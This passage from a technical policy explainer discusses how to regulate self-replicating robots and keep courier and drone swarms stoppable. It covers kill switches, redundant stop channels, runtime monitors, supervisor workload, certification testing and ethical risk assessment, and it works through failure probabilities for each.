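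Researchers are also trying to reduce these machines' need for human help, which now limits them. Zhang and colleagues are working on autonomous assembly and plan to test whether a copy can reproduce. Wyder and colleagues call applications of their approach "distant but inevitable" and want to create a self-sustaining robot ecology. Lipson worked on both projects. His reassurance still holds because people make all the modules, but he accepts that robots that no longer needed people would raise many questions.

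There is a strong case for waiting to write detailed rules, since nobody knows what an advanced replicating robot would look like. There is less reason to delay a simple requirement that machines able to build copies of themselves depend on at least one part supplied from outside. This would place almost no burden on today's researchers, because all their machines already meet it.

Regulators could also ask developers to report progress towards a machine that makes its own parts. Freitas and Merkle describe a research plan by the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel that could provide a scale. A robot first assembles a copy of itself from a few complex parts. After each success, researchers double the number of parts and halve the complexity of each. The seal, with five complex modules, is near the start of the scale. After ten rounds, a robot that started with five parts would have to assemble 5,120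 much simpler ones. Stricter rules could take effect at an agreed point on this scale, or as soon as copies began making further copies without human help.

### Is a standard enough if one person ignores it?

Most safety standards are useful even if a few companies ignore them. A company that builds unsafe courier robots can endanger people only with the robots it makes. But if a machine could make all its own parts, and the number of machines doubled every day, one offender could go from a single machine to about a million in 20 days.

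Jacobstein similarly argues that even if a ban on dangerous nanotechnology were 99.99 percent effective, the remaining 0.01 percent could develop it. Among 10,000 laboratories, that would be one. A voluntary standard would be even weaker than a ban.

Freitas and Merkle therefore wanted national and international law to prohibit all replicators except "inherently safe" ones, by which they meant replicators that cannot evolve and do not compete with living things for resources. Rothblatt proposed a treaty that would give one international organisation the exclusive right to produce self-replicators. According to Lewis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil responded that defending against malicious replicators would require self-replicating machines.

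Jacobstein was less confident that treaties would work. Massive violations of the biological weapons treaty began almost immediately. Controls on nuclear weapons have been partly effective because their raw materials are hard to obtain, but molecular machines might be built from carbon, which is available everywhere. Jacobstein also feared that very strict rules would drive research underground, and wanted systems that could detect and disable dangerous replicators.

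Today's replicating robots are closer to the nuclear case, because they need motors, chips and batteries that they cannot make. Someone who ignored every rule about counters would still have to get these parts from a supplier. Most of the parts are ordinary products that governments could not sensibly restrict, so designers would have to make the robots depend on one unusual part that few companies produce. The law could then require those companies to record who buys the part and limit how many each customer may buy.

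A standard would support such a law by stating how to test whether robots depend on the restricted part. An inspector could give a robot or a group of its copies every other part and see whether they could finish a working machine. Developers would need to repeat the test whenever they gave the robots new tools or materials, because the robots might then be able to make the part themselves and no longer need the supplier.

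## How can people stop a swarm when part of it has failed?

Cutting off the supply of a vital part keeps a swarm from growing, but it does not stop the robots that already exist. People need an override to stop them, and it has to work even when some robots or radios are broken.

Designers try to make swarms hard to disable. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) lists the removal of single points of failure among the advantages of decentralised control. But a single point of failure, such as a central computer, could also let one person stop the whole swarm.

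Swarms that tolerate lost robots can also be harder to stop. When a courier robot breaks down, its neighbours take over its parcels. If an operator switches off a courier because its task is dangerous, the neighbours may take over that task too, since they cannot tell a deliberate stop from a breakdown. A group with a leader can likewise replace a leader that the operator has switched off. In a drone system for reading electricity meters, a backup drone takes command immediately if the leader crashes or loses contact, according to *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (2025). The operator therefore has to cancel the task for the whole group as well as stop the robot.

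Tolerance of lost links is just as much of a problem, because a courier robot that keeps working when a building blocks its radio will also keep working when it misses an order to stop.

### Safe states on the ground, in the air and on water

A safe state is a condition in which a robot is unlikely to hurt anyone even if nobody does anything more. For a courier robot, this usually means standing at the side of the pavement with its motors off and its brakes on. The brakes should lock when the power fails, or a courier on a hill could roll away.

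A courier robot stopped in the middle of a road is not in a safe state, so an ordinary stop order should let it finish crossing. Crossing a 9-metre road takes six seconds at full speed. An emergency order should halt the robot at once, for example if it is about to hit someone or can no longer steer.

A drone in flight cannot simply switch off. In May 2026, almost 90 of about a thousand show drones fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour in a failure blamed on radio interference. Nobody was hurt. In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, Mejias and Roberts (2026) point out that an aircraft in trouble cannot pull over like a car. It has to find a place to land and judge the danger to people there, since the nearest place may not be the safest. It then has to reach that place, perhaps with the same fault that caused the emergency.

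Hovering gives a drone time only until its battery runs low, and only if it can hold its position. In the Melbourne accident, the pilot ordered the drones to hold, according to DroneXL (2025), but the wind was too strong for them.

The safety of automatic landing also depends on where the drone is. *SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes a research swarm in which a safety program lands any drone that leaves a set zone or whose position estimate becomes too uncertain. This works well in the indoor test hall, but over a city the same program could land a drone on a busy road.

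A boat with its motors off drifts 300 metres in ten minutes in a current of half a metre per second. Its safe state may be to anchor or to hold its position away from shipping, which takes power. An underwater robot can be built to float up when its power fails, but it could then surface in front of a ship.

A stopped robot can still be a hazard to the others. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that the drones in its model keep a safe distance however many are destroyed or join, provided that newcomers start far enough away and every drone's collision filter works at every step. Destroyed drones disappear from the model, whereas a courier robot that breaks down on the pavement remains an obstacle for the others to avoid.

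### Stop, recall, isolation and takeover

People can intervene in four main ways, and a good override offers all of them.

| Order | What happens | When it is useful | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Every robot goes to the nearest safe state and stays there | People are in danger, or nobody knows the cause of a fault | Stopped robots block a door or crossing |
| Recall | The robots return to their base | They can still navigate reliably | They collide or form a queue |
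| Isolation | Some robots stop, and the rest take over their work and ignore their messages | The operator knows which robots are faulty | The other robots may have the same fault |
| Human takeover | A person steers a robot or gives a group new orders | The robots face a situation their program does not cover | One person can attend to only a few robots |

A recall needs a plan for keeping the robots apart. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) gives each drone its own altitude for the flight home. Courier robots share the same pavement, so the operator would have to recall them in small groups.

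Isolating a failed robot has to include stopping its motors, because a courier robot that the others have voted out, as in Zakir and colleagues' system, can still run into someone.

During a takeover, robots may briefly follow different authorities. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) proposes letting robots in one area switch to local control while the rest stay under central control. When the central controller reconnects, its signal takes time to spread, so some robots obey it while their neighbours still follow the local rules. The paper suggests a minimum time between switches to keep robots from switching back and forth. Courier robots could also wait at the side of the pavement until they and their neighbours have confirmed which authority to follow.

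Sometimes the best choice is not to intervene. WDBO reports that the drones the Orlando pilot allowed to continue finished their show without further incident.

### The US Army's kill switch

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a stop system that a US Army laboratory built for tests with up to eight drones. The laboratory's rules required an operator and a safety observer for each drone, so eight drones needed 16 people. Even with enough people, they could have trouble telling which drone in a group was malfunctioning.

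Each drone carries a unit with its own radio, battery and small processor. When the unit receives a kill order, it opens an electronic switch that cuts power to the flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone in the air. The unit works even if that computer has frozen. One person on the ground has a numbered switch for each drone and another that disables all eight. The ground station repeats the order about seven times a second while the switch is on, so one lost message makes little difference.

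In a bench test with indicator lights instead of drones, all eight units responded within a fraction of a second. Some confirmations arrived late because the ground radio could not process so many replies at once. The team then tried the system on a real drone on the ground with its rotors spinning. The flight controller lost power almost immediately, but the rotors turned for another 2.5 seconds because the motor controllers had a separate power supply. In a range test, a unit in a truck stayed in contact up to 664 metres away, apart from brief gaps that disappeared when the team adjusted the antenna.

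The report does not include a flight test. A kill order in flight would crash the drone, because the flight controller restarts disarmed and cannot restore stable flight. Marshall and Everson therefore recommend developing a "soft kill" that would allow a controlled landing.

The system would need major changes for a larger swarm. The radios crashed if they received 21 standard messages at the same time, so the engineers shortened every message to one byte. One byte leaves no room for a digital signature, and a signature matters more in a city than on a restricted military range. Marshall and Everson recommend a different radio for groups of more than eight.

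If a unit loses contact with the ground, it does not stop the drone. A radio fault therefore cannot crash a healthy drone, but a runaway drone beyond radio range keeps flying.

### Emergency control for a group of drones

*Architecture for Emergency Control of Autonomous UAV Ensembles* (Schörner, Wanninger and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with gentler options, built at the University of Augsburg. The pilot uses a tablet attached to a radio remote control to order drones to hold position, land or return home. The pilot can also steer them by hand or cut their motors. The motor-cut button must be pressed twice. Each command can go to one drone, a selected few or the whole group, and lights on the drones show which ones the pilot has selected.

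The pilot's orders travel on a separate channel from the program that runs the mission, so the pilot can still intervene if that program fails. Sending an order to all the drones at once also prevents one from flying into another that has already stopped.

The researchers first tested a single drone flying at up to 2 metres per second, and introduced a fault that made it leave its path. The pilot took about 1.2 seconds to order it to hold its position, and the signal took another 0.8 seconds. The drone stopped 5.7 seconds after the fault began. When the pilot cut the motors instead, the drone was on the ground in less than 3.5 seconds, but it went about a metre farther off course because it kept moving forward as it fell. Cutting the motors also causes more damage, so ordering the drone to hold is better if it can still do so.

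In the second test, four drones flew indoors in a line, 1.5 metres apart, as if carrying a fragile cable. An artificial fault stopped some drones while the others flew on. The pilot ordered all four to hold, moved the stopped drones back into line by hand and landed the group together. The drones travelled an average of one metre between the fault and the stop. The order took an average of 0.65 seconds to arrive, and this time does not increase with the number of drones.

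These reaction times are probably optimistic, because the pilot knew that something would go wrong. Even so, with a 2-second delay, a courier would travel 3 metres before braking and 3.75 metres before stopping. When a courier itself detects a pedestrian, it stops in 1.05 metres. Human overrides are useful against faults that last, but they are too slow to replace a robot's own collision avoidance.

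### Getting the order to all 200 couriers

An operator could stop the courier swarm through three channels:

- **A stop radio:** each courier has a separate receiver, with its own battery, that can cut power to the motors and apply the brakes.
- **Neighbours:** each courier that receives the order over its ordinary radio repeats it to the robots nearby.
- **Silence:** the operator normally broadcasts a contact signal, and a timer in each courier stops the robot if the signal disappears. To stop the swarm, the operator turns the signal off.

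Passing the order between neighbours works only if the robots are within radio range of one another. If 200 couriers are spread evenly over a square kilometre, they are about 70 metres apart, so radios that reach 30 metres would leave many of them cut off. With a range of 140 metres, each courier would have about 12 neighbours, and the order could cross the district in eight hops. If each hop took a tenth of a second, the last courier would receive the order in less than a second. Robots must keep their radios on after they stop, or the first ones to obey would not pass the order on.

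Suppose each channel fails to stop 5 percent of the robots. With one channel, 10 of the 200 couriers keep moving on average. If the three channels fail independently, the chance that a particular courier misses all of them is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

The chance that at least one of the 200 robots keeps moving is then 1 − (1 − 0.000125)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 percent, which is about one stop in 40.

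Repeating the order on one channel may not work as well as sending it on several. If robots miss the order because of random interference, sending it three times helps as much as using three channels. But if 5 percent of the robots have broken receivers, they will miss every repetition.

The larger danger is a common-cause failure. For example, all three channels might rely on the same faulty brake software, which an update installed on every robot overnight. If that software fails in 1 percent of stops, and all 200 couriers keep moving each time, an average of 2 robots per stop keep moving, compared with 0.025 from independent failures. A fourth independent channel would cut the chance that independent failures leave any robot moving from 2.5 percent to about 0.1 percent, but it would not reduce the 1 percent chance of the software failure.

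The 1 percent figure is only an assumption, but shared causes played a part in all three large light-show accidents. The Melbourne drones faced the same wind, wrong settings affected the whole Orlando formation, and investigators or commentators blamed radio interference for the Sydney accident. Research swarms can share weaknesses too. The drones that Toumieh and colleagues flew planned their own paths, but they all received their positions from one external camera system through a central computer.

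*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copies of the same equipment can share a design fault, so engineers try to use different methods or sensors instead of adding more copies. A courier's stop radio could bypass the main software and act directly on the brakes. The contact timer adds a different kind of protection because jamming the radio triggers it. The timer should run on a separate chip so that it keeps working if the main computer freezes.

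### How long should a robot wait for contact?

A contact timer that is too impatient stops healthy robots, while one that is too patient lets a runaway robot travel farther. Suppose the operator sends one contact signal a second, each courier misses 5 percent of them at random, and the timer stops a robot after three misses in a row. The number of false stops in an hour is about:

200 robots × 3,600 signals × 0.05³ = 90

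Customers would complain about that many false stops, and staff might be tempted to turn the timers off. If the timer waits for five misses, there are about 0.2 false stops an hour (200 × 3,600 × 0.05⁵), or one every four or five hours. But a courier at full speed then travels 7.5 metres instead of 4.5 before the timer expires, and needs another 0.75 metres to brake.

The operator can reduce both problems by sending the signal more often. If the operator sends five signals a second and the timer expires after six missed signals, a courier travels only 1.8 metres before the timer expires. The whole swarm would have about one false stop every 18 hours.

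The number of false stops depends heavily on the quality of the radio link. Toumieh and colleagues lost only 0.2 percent of messages when they flew six drones indoors. At that rate, even the three-miss timer with one signal a second would stop a courier by mistake only about once a week. But on a street, losses come in clusters. A courier that passes behind a building may miss ten signals in a row, so false stops could be much more common than these calculations suggest.

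A robot that loses contact can slow down in stages. A courier could drop to half speed after one second without contact, then pull over and wait after three seconds. It would start again only after receiving several valid signals, so that a weak connection did not make it stop and start repeatedly. Drones need a different response, and in the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, a drone that loses contact with the swarm flies back to base.

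### A monitor that can overrule the main program

A robot may also need to stop before anyone on the ground notices a fault. Engineers often use a design called Simplex for this. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal work, a simpler controller keeps the robot safe, and a decision module switches to the simpler controller if the high-performance one is about to do something dangerous. The module can switch back once the robot is safe and stable.

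The safe controller does not have to do the same job as the main one, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. A courier's main program has to recognise pedestrians, plan routes and share out parcels, which makes it too complicated to verify completely. The safe controller only has to brake and stay put. The decision module could compare the clear distance ahead with the distance the robot needs to stop:

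stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 1.5 metres per second, this gives 1.05 metres. If the nearest obstacle is 1.2 metres away and the main program is still commanding full speed, the module should take over.

Giacomossi and colleagues have designed a version for drone swarms. A separate hardware monitor on each drone checks the motors, battery, navigation and radio, and it can override the software that coordinates the swarm. It also alerts the other drones to the fault so they can take over the drone's work. In an example they worked through on paper, the monitor detects a damaged motor within 0.05 seconds, limits the drone's speed by 0.1 seconds, and sends the alert to the swarm by 0.2 seconds.

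They also calculated how reliable the monitor has to be. They assumed that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor's hardware once in 100 million, and they wanted less than one uncontrolled crash per drone in 10 million hours. If *C* is the share of failures that the monitor catches:

0.0001 × (1 − *C*) + 0.00000001 < 0.0000001

This requires *C* to be above 0.9991, so the monitor must miss fewer than 9 failures in 10,000. If the flight computer failed ten times as often, the monitor would have to miss fewer than 9 in 100,000.

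The team has not built or flown the system, which is meant for drones heavier than 10 kilograms. The calculation also covers only one drone. For a swarm of 200, the same target allows about one crash per 50,000 hours of swarm flight, if the failures are independent. The calculation does not cover a mistake in the monitor's design, which could affect all 200 drones at once.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites two earlier Simplex designs for groups of robots, so Giacomossi and colleagues overstate when they write that such monitors remain unexplored for groups.

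*Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, warns that monitors that protect single machines may still fail to protect a group. When 20 courier robots block a hospital door, each is standing still at a safe distance from people, so none of their individual monitors is triggered. The group needs a monitor too, such as the device at the door that gives out waiting places. TII expects monitoring to become exponentially harder as a fleet grows, but this may be too pessimistic if each robot needs to check only its neighbours.

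### How many robots can one person supervise?

*New Air Traffic Control*, by the drone software company TempestDroneworx, compares a pilot who supervises several drones to an air traffic controller. The company claims that its methods exceed existing levels of safety. The comparison to a controller is only partly convincing, because a controller directs aircraft whose own pilots can deal with an engine failure. A drone has no pilot on board, so its supervisor may have to handle the emergency too.

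A supervisor who can handle a swarm's average workload may still be unable to cope when many robots need help at once. If each courier needs two minutes of help once in an eight-hour shift, the swarm creates 400 minutes of work in a 480-minute shift, which one person could just about manage. But if 30 couriers get stuck together at a flooded street, the last one waits an hour for help. The supervisor therefore needs to be able to give group orders in an emergency and can help individual couriers later.

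In the Melbourne accident, the pilot tried to bring the drones back one at a time, according to UAS Vision's *Strong Winds Blamed for 427 Drones Falling into River*. This is hard with a large swarm because, at five seconds per drone, recalling 500 would take more than 40 minutes.

Supervisors also need to see relevant information in time to act on it. The Melbourne pilot did not know that the control software could display the wind speed affecting the drones (Australian Aviation's *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River*). The investigators stressed that pilots need to know their system's functions and that active alerts are needed (ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025)). An alert such as "wind above limit, do not launch" is more useful than a wind speed that the pilot has to find on a screen.

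Schörner and colleagues suggest dividing a large swarm into smaller groups, each with its own pilot. Four supervisors could each watch 50 couriers. Each courier would have to stay in its group or transfer clearly to another supervisor. Otherwise, two supervisors might each assume that the other was dealing with a robot.

### Could someone misuse the override?

An override that can stop 200 robots is an attractive target. A criminal could use it to halt deliveries across a district or, worse, take control of the robots. The risk is greater for an army, because an enemy that could imitate the stop order might disable its whole swarm. An official with access to the override could also use it to punish a company or block deliveries to a protest. Some designers might therefore conclude that a swarm is safer without an override.

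Giacomossi and colleagues class both unauthorised control of a swarm and a collision between several drones as catastrophic, and they set a target for each of less than once in a billion hours. Such a target makes more sense for accidents than for attacks, because attackers can choose their moment and keep trying.

The risk of misuse justifies protecting the override, but not leaving it out. Without an override, people could not stop a swarm after a faulty update or an attack on its ordinary software. Authentication, such as signed orders, keeps most outsiders from using the override. Designers can also limit what each order does. In a delivery swarm, a false stop order makes parcels late, while a false takeover could send robots into traffic. Stopping the swarm should therefore be easy, and taking control of it or restarting it should be harder.

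Sharing authority can help ensure that someone is available to stop the swarm. Suppose a courier swarm's operator, the city and the police each have someone on duty who is available within a minute 95 percent of the time. If any one of them can stop the swarm, nobody will be available within a minute in about one in 8,000 emergencies. If two must agree, the stop will be delayed in about one in 140. It is therefore sensible to let one person stop the couriers but require two to restart them or take control of the whole swarm. The system should record who gave each order so that someone else can review it later.

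One person acting alone should be able to order drones to land or return, but not to cut their motors. Cutting the motors of a whole group could injure people below, so it should require a second person unless a drone is about to cause greater harm.

Authentication can also prevent a legitimate stop, such as when a certificate has expired. Each courier should therefore have a physical stop button that needs no password. Electronic Design's *Are Safe Robot Swarms Possible?* (2012) suggested several kill switches for large autonomous vehicles that people have to move around. Anyone could misuse a courier's button, but they would stop only one robot at a time.

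### What should a standard measure?

A requirement that every robot have an emergency stop would not be enough, because the 10 couriers that miss an order might all have one. A standard should measure how the whole swarm responds, including when some of its equipment has failed:

- How many robots are still moving 2, 5 and 10 seconds after the order, and how far the slowest one to stop has travelled.
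- How these results change when the main radio is off, a tenth of the stop receivers are broken, or the swarm has split into two groups that cannot communicate.
- Which stop channels still work after the loss of each part they share, such as a power supply, a software update or a source of position data.
- How many false stops occur per hour on real streets, where buildings interrupt the signal.
- Whether the stopped robots are in a safe state and leave crossings and entrances clear.
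- How many simultaneous faults one supervisor can handle before someone has to wait too long.
- Whether any robot starts moving again without permission.

The standard should set limits for the worst results as well as the average, because a system could have an excellent average by stopping 199 couriers in one second and still let the last one continue into a crowd. Limits should also depend on the type of robot. A courier might have to stop within 2 metres of receiving an order, whereas a drone might have several minutes to reach a safe landing place, provided it stays under control and away from people.

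## How can anyone check that a swarm meets a standard?

A limit on how far couriers may travel after a stop order is useful only if someone can check that the whole swarm stays within it. Testing couriers one at a time cannot show this, because the swarm's behaviour also depends on how many robots there are, where they work and who made them.

### Why certifying one robot does not certify the swarm

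Adding robots can change a swarm's behaviour abruptly. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that at a critical number of robots, a group works either almost perfectly or hardly at all. They suspect that a real group of the most efficient size may seem to work well while it is already heading for a breakdown. A short test at that size could therefore pass a swarm that would later fail.

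Faults can also do more damage in a larger swarm. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately caused failures and found that reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew if the robots had worst-case partial failures. A robot with failed motors but a working radio can hold back its neighbours, whereas one that breaks down completely drops out of the group.

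Where a swarm is tested matters because laboratories leave out much of what goes wrong outside. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, flew eight drones outdoors. Each drone repeatedly calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, broadcast the box, and braked if it overlapped with another drone's. The team ordered all eight to fly to the same point, and none collided. But each drone received only about 60 percent of the messages it should have, whereas the team's simulator had assumed a perfect network. Two drones also had much longer worst-case delays than the other six, although all eight had identical equipment and software.

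Such trials are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms and found that only 8 percent included an outdoor experiment, and 1 percent included one with more than three drones.

Two companies' courier robots could each pass a test with their own kind and still collide with each other on a shared pavement. Suppose all the robots travel at 1.5 metres per second, and company A's slow by 1.5 metres per second every second while company B's slow by half as much. If each robot starts braking 0.2 seconds after the one in front, a gap of 0.3 metres is enough between two A robots or two B robots, but a B robot behind an A robot needs 1.05 metres.

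A single successful trial is weak evidence because chance affects the result. If a swarm gets stuck in one run out of five from the same starting positions, it will pass one trial 80 percent of the time and three in a row about half the time. An inspector needs 14 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once.

### Ten questions about a swarm

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before deploying a swarm. It applies the questions to an imaginary group of 100 small floating robots that measure pollution in a harbour and show the results with coloured lights. The table groups the questions as Winfield and colleagues do.

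| Level | Question | Example from the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Can one robot physically harm people, animals or the environment? | A seabird might swallow a robot that is too small |
| Robot | Can one robot's behaviour make the operation unsafe? | A disturbed sensor might make its light flicker and alarm residents |
| Robot | Can someone hack a single robot? | A simple robot offers fewer ways in |
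| Swarm | Is this an ethical use of a swarm? | Measuring pollution helps the public, but the robots must respect privacy |
| Swarm | Does the swarm comply with the law? | Harbour, environmental and safety rules apply |
| Swarm | Can people find out why the swarm failed? | The robots or an outside camera could keep short recordings |
| Swarm | Can users prevent unwanted behaviour? | An operator can broadcast a stop message |
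| Swarm | Can the swarm's emergent behaviour cause physical harm? | Robots that gather in one place might damage boats |
| Swarm | Can a failure of that behaviour make the operation unsafe? | The swarm might miss pollution or raise a false alarm |
| Swarm | Can an attacker subvert the swarm? | Someone might add false robots or fake pollutants |

The answers can conflict. In the harbour, a stop message sends all the robots to one area for collection, but a separate safeguard keeps them from crowding because a dense group could damage boats. Engineers who answered each question separately might miss the conflict. Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, call the design of large swarms for the real world "a mess", a term from systems thinking for connected problems that people cannot solve one at a time.

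The checklist is a good way to find hazards, but Hunt and Hauert call it preliminary, and it does not define what counts as a satisfactory answer. For dangerous pollutants, they suggest a rigorous approval process like the one US regulators use for medicines.

### The AERoS process

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, offer a way to turn such questions into measurable requirements. They adapted their process from safety guidance on machine learning. Their example is a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors, where robots collect, store and return jackets. The process has six stages:

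1. **Scope:** developers describe the robots, the place and the hazards, such as a blocked exit. The cloakroom robots have cameras, laser distance sensors and Bluetooth, and they exchange information only with nearby robots.
2. **Safety requirements:** developers set limits for the group, including when some robots are faulty. In the cloakroom, robots must travel at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor. Fewer than 10 percent may stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area.
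3. **Data:** developers decide what the tests must include, such as floors that slope by up to 20 degrees and robots whose communications have failed.
4. **Behaviour:** developers choose rules for the individual robots and test whether they produce the right group behaviour.
5. **Verification:** developers check each requirement with a suitable method, such as simulation for a broken wheel motor or a mathematical model for robots that stand still.
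6. **Deployment:** developers install the rules on real robots, list the differences they expect between tests and everyday use, and run trials in a place where they can safely shut down the whole group.

At every stage the developers also add to a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that the swarm is safe enough.

The 2023 paper mainly showed how to write requirements. A specialist in safety-critical systems reviewed them, and the team checked almost all of them in a simulation of its laboratory, a 4-by-4-metre room. The paper did not include a worked example of the whole process, which it left to later research. TII calls AERoS "a good first effort" in *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*.

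The numbers in such requirements need care when a swarm changes size. If fewer than 10 percent of the robots may stand still, a group of five breaks the rule as soon as one robot stops. The courier swarm could have 19 stationary robots and still comply, although 19 couriers side by side are enough to block the hospital door. If the area by the door counted as a delivery area, those robots would be exempt from the limit.

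### What the cloakroom tests found

The Bristol group has since tested part of the example. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024; published by an IEEE conference in 2025), five robots searched a room 3.7 metres square for three carriers to take to a delivery area. The main requirement was that no robot enter a red zone in front of the fire exit. No more than one robot could be in a buffer zone around it.

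The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed simulations with realistic physics, and five trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also used model checking, a type of formal verification in which a program examines every state that a mathematical model can reach. If the model can break a rule, the program can produce an example of how.

All the methods showed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule, but they gave different results for how badly. In the detailed simulations, a robot was in the red zone for an average of 46 seconds per run, compared with 73 seconds in the real room. More than one robot was in the buffer zone for 11 seconds in simulation and 44 in reality. If a standard had allowed 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in the real room.

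The failure that the methods agreed on was obvious, because the robots moved at random and had no way to recognise the fire exit. Detecting such a failure is easier than establishing that a swarm is safe. Five real trials are also too few to measure the simulator's error. The model checking was not fully independent evidence either, because the researchers built the model from simulation data, so a correct proof about the model could still contain the simulator's mistakes.

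The tests gave the designers a problem to fix, and the researchers suggest adding a radio beacon at the exit that signals robots to stay away. They could then repeat all four checks. They also noticed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding obstacles and each other than working. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) discusses a similar mix of methods for teams of people and robots, and lists extending it beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem.

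### Ethical risk assessment

AERoS is mostly about safety, but Winfield and colleagues want developers to look for social and environmental harm as well. Their 2025 framework centres on ethical risk assessment, in which a team lists what could go wrong, judges how likely it is and proposes remedies. They follow BS 8611, which defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, social or environmental well-being, and groups hazards as societal, application, commercial or environmental. For a swarm, the team has to consider each hazard both for a single robot and for the group.

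Engineers and stakeholders carry out the assessment together after the stakeholder group has accepted the idea and engineers have written a specification. Stakeholders take part because people without technical training may think of different problems. Both groups review the design again after simulations, trials with real robots and formal checks, and can demand changes before anyone deploys the swarm.

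Winfield and colleagues worked through an example with courier robots that belong to local communities and pass parcels to each other. Three of their ten risks show the method:

| Risk | Estimated likelihood | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Robots hit people or block important routes | Medium | Make the robots small, visible and audible, and keep them from gathering |
| Someone uses the swarm for a crime, such as carrying drugs | Medium | Identify senders and let local authorities check parcels at random |
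| Residents do not trust the swarm | High | Let residents help to design, own and control it |

The table is useful for planning but too coarse for a safety decision. A collision and a blocked route share a single "medium" rating, though they differ greatly in severity and likely frequency. A standard would have to separate them and set a test for each.

### A board, a log and an investigation

Winfield and colleagues propose that a governance board supervise the swarm once it is working. Its members would include stakeholders, the head of the operating team and at least one independent expert, who would chair it. The board could order changes if it found a serious safety problem or a breach of the agreed values. It would watch the swarm closely during a probation period and more lightly after that. A serious accident would put the swarm back on probation.

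A board needs authority from outside the company, because an operator that had set up its own board could ignore an expensive order or replace the members. A city could prevent this by requiring the operator to obey the board as a condition of its licence.

The board would see summaries of the swarm's data and could examine the full logs. The logs would record each robot's battery, sensor readings, movements and behaviour, the positions of the whole group, and anything the operators did. Storage is not a serious obstacle, at least for the safety messages, because one courier sending 16,000 bits per second produces about 58 megabytes in an eight-hour shift, and all 200 produce about 11.5 gigabytes.

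Investigators need to combine the robots' logs. When four couriers block a crossing, each robot's log shows only that it was correctly waiting for the robot on its right. Investigators can see that the four were waiting for one another in a circle once they put the logs together, which requires accurate clocks and, if the robots come from different companies, a common format. They can also use a log of commands to distinguish an operator's mistake from a software fault. In the system that Majeed and Majid built to turn spoken orders into swarm plans, engineers can record the translated order, the plan, the checker's decision and what happened when the robots carried out the plan.

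Detailed logs can conflict with privacy. If courier robots had to delete messages about pedestrians after ten seconds, they would also delete evidence about a collision. Robots could instead overwrite such data continually but save the last few minutes if they detect an impact or someone presses the stop button. A near miss might involve neither, so operators would also need a way to save the data by hand.

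After an accident, an independent team appointed by the board would ask what happened, why, and how to keep it from happening again. If the board had shut down the swarm, the operator would have to carry out the team's recommendations before restarting it. Winfield and colleagues also want near misses investigated, a practice that has made flying safer. They knew of no research specifically on investigating swarm accidents.

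### How many hours of testing are enough?

Suppose a standard requires that a swarm have a serious failure less than once in 10,000 hours. If failures happen at random and at a constant average rate, the chance that a test ends without one is:

chance of no failure = e^(−hours tested ÷ average hours between failures)

A swarm that averages one failure per 10,000 hours has about a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of running for 30,000 hours without a failure. If the requirement is at most one failure per 10,000 hours on average, a tester who sees no failures in 30,000 hours can therefore be 95 percent confident that the swarm meets it. If the swarm fails once during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 hours in total for the same confidence.

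The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) applies this reasoning to drones. Its guidance, *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, sets the required number of hours without failure according to SAIL, a scale of how confident a regulator must be that a flight will stay under control. The requirement rises from 30 hours at level 1 to 30,000 at level 4.

At eight hours a day, the courier swarm would need more than ten years to complete 30,000 hours. Its operator might prefer to count each robot's hours separately, because 200 robots accumulate 30,000 robot-hours in 150 hours, or 19 working days. This is reasonable for faults that affect robots one at a time, such as a worn motor, but not for failures of the group, because in any given hour the 200 couriers share the same weather, streets and software, and affect each other's movements. For example, 30,000 robot-hours collected over 19 dry days in July would not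 show how the swarm behaves on ice.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss:

independent hours = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of robots, and *r* measures how strongly their failures occur together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if all the robots always fail at once. An hour with 200 robots counts as fewer than ten independent robot-hours if *r* is 0.1, and as only one if *r* is 1. Nobody knows the value of *r* for a swarm that has not yet been in service.

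The same problem affects driverless cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that data from these cars can cluster by route and weather, change after software updates and contain failures with a common cause.

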